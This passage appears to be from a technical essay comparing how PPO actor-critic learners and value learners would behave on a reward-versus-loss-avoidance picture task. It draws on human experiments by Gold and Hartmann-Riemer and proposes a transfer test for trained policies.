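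On each trial of the learning phase, participants saw one of four fixed pairs of pictures and chose a picture from it. In two of the pairs, the better picture usually won 10 cents and the worse one usually won nothing. In the other two, the better picture usually avoided a loss of 10 cents and the worse one usually lost 10 cents. The better picture had the good outcome on 90% of trials in one pair of each kind and on 80% in the other. After 160 trials, participants chose between new combinations of the same pictures, without feedback.

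If the worse picture has the good outcome on the remaining 10% of trials, the expected payoffs in the 90% pairs are:

- +9 cents for the frequent winner and +1 cent for the infrequent winner, which appeared together.
- −1 cent for the frequent loss-avoider and −9 cents for the infrequent loss-avoider, which also appeared together.

The task has the same structure as the two-room game. In each pair, the better picture is worth 8 cents more than the worse one, and the two pairs differ in level by 10 cents. Choosing the better picture leads to a better outcome than expected in both pairs, so an actor that learns from advantages gets the same signal for the frequent winner as for the frequent loss-avoider. A learner that stores action-values assigns the frequent winner a value 10 cents higher.

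We can work out what PPO should do in the simplest case, where the actor stores one score per picture and applies the softmax function to the two scores on display. Whenever an update raises one score, it lowers the other by the same amount, whatever the weight on the action. If all the scores start at 0, the two scores in a pair always add up to 0, so they cannot reflect the level of the pair. If training uses raw advantages and a separate entropy bonus of weight 4, with payoffs in cents, the score gap settles at $8/4 = 2$ in both pairs. The better pictures end with a score of +1 and the worse ones with −1. The table compares this actor with a learner whose scores are its action-values divided by 4.

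| New pair | Expected payoffs | Actor picks the one listed first | Value learner picks the one listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent winner, frequent loss-avoider | +9 and −1 | 50% | 92% |
| Infrequent winner, frequent loss-avoider | +1 and −1 | 12% | 62% |
| Infrequent winner, infrequent loss-avoider | +1 and −9 | 50% | 92% |
| Frequent winner, infrequent loss-avoider | +9 and −9 | 88% | 99% |

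Both learners choose the better picture 88% of the time in the original pairs, so no test on those pairs could tell them apart.

People's choices fell between those of a value learner and those of an actor. Hartmann-Riemer and colleagues repeated an experiment by Gold and colleagues, analyzing 57 patients and 18 healthy participants. All groups preferred the frequent winner to the frequent loss-avoider, as a value learner would, but they also preferred the frequent loss-avoider to the infrequent winner, as an actor would, although the infrequent winner was worth more. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, patients with severe apathy had failed to prefer the frequent winner, but the repetition found no link with apathy. Gold and colleagues modeled their participants as a blend of an actor-critic and a Q-learner. The key parameter was how much each of the two influenced behavior, according to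 *COMPASS*, a paper on software for fitting such models.

The payoffs in the experiment measure this blend only roughly. Suppose a chooser gives weight $w$ to the value learner's score gap and $1-w$ to the actor's. The chooser prefers the frequent winner to the frequent loss-avoider when $w > 0$, and the frequent loss-avoider to the infrequent winner when $8(1-w) > 2w$, or $w < 0.8$. Observing both preferences therefore shows only that $w$ is between 0 and 0.8. With the payoffs of the two-room game (10 and 8 against 2 and 0), the second preference would reverse at $w = 0.25$, so an experimenter can narrow this range much further by varying the distance between the levels.

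The test also has a flaw, which PPO avoids when there are two options because its gradient changes both scores. In the simplest textbook actor-critic, each prediction error changes only the preference for the chosen option. If the critic starts at 0 and learns at rate $\alpha$ while the actor learns at rate $\eta$, the preferences in a pair add up to $\eta/\alpha$ times the value the critic has learned for that pair. Because of the errors the critic makes while it is still learning, the preferences come to reflect the pair's level, and such an actor would come to prefer the frequent winner without storing any action-values. A preference for the frequent winner is thus weaker evidence of a value estimate in people than it seems.

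To run the test on a PPO policy, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Build a one-step game in which each episode shows two symbols from a fixed pair, in random positions, and pays for the one the policy picks. Use many pairs at several different levels.
2. Give the actor a network that scores each symbol separately, so that it can handle combinations it has never met. Without this, its response to a new pair could be arbitrary.
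3. Train with the settings under study, including an entropy bonus or KL penalty, until the probabilities in the original pairs stop changing.
4. Freeze the parameters, show the new pairs, and read the probabilities directly from the network. Unlike with people, there is no need to sample choices.
5. Repeat with different random seeds and with the symbols reassigned to other payoffs, because a network's starting scores are random and some symbols will begin with an advantage over others.

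A Q-learner with the same network should play the same game as a positive control. If it doesn't prefer the high-level symbols in new pairs, the test can't detect value in this setup. The most informative comparison would be PPO with and without shared layers. With shared layers, the critic's loss would put the level of each pair into the activations that the actor's output uses. The transfer choices would then show whether this information affects behavior or stays unused, and the disagreement between actor and critic in CoinRun suggests that it can stay unused.

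The test can also measure a symbol's value in cents if the game contains signs that promise an exact payment, like the one above the lever in the two-room game. Suppose the training episodes include choices between two signs, each promising between 0 and 10 cents, so that the policy learns to read them. After training, the researcher offers a choice between a symbol and a sign, and raises the number on the sign until the policy chooses each equally often. That number is the symbol's value to the policy.

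For the actor with one score per option, equal starting scores and an equal mix of signs, the indifference points would be 9 cents for the frequent winner and 1 cent for the infrequent winner, which are both correct. But the frequent and infrequent loss-avoiders would also have indifference points of 9 cents and 1 cent, so the policy would turn down a sure payment of 8 cents for a symbol that loses a cent on average. The 8-cent gap within each pair is correct, even with advantage normalization, because the symbols and the signs are in the same batches and the code divides both by the same number. (Normalizing within each prompt, as GRPO does, would make the gap wrong.) The winners' values are correct only because of the range chosen for the signs. With signs between 0 and 20 cents, all four indifference points would rise by 5 cents, which would put the frequent winner at 14.
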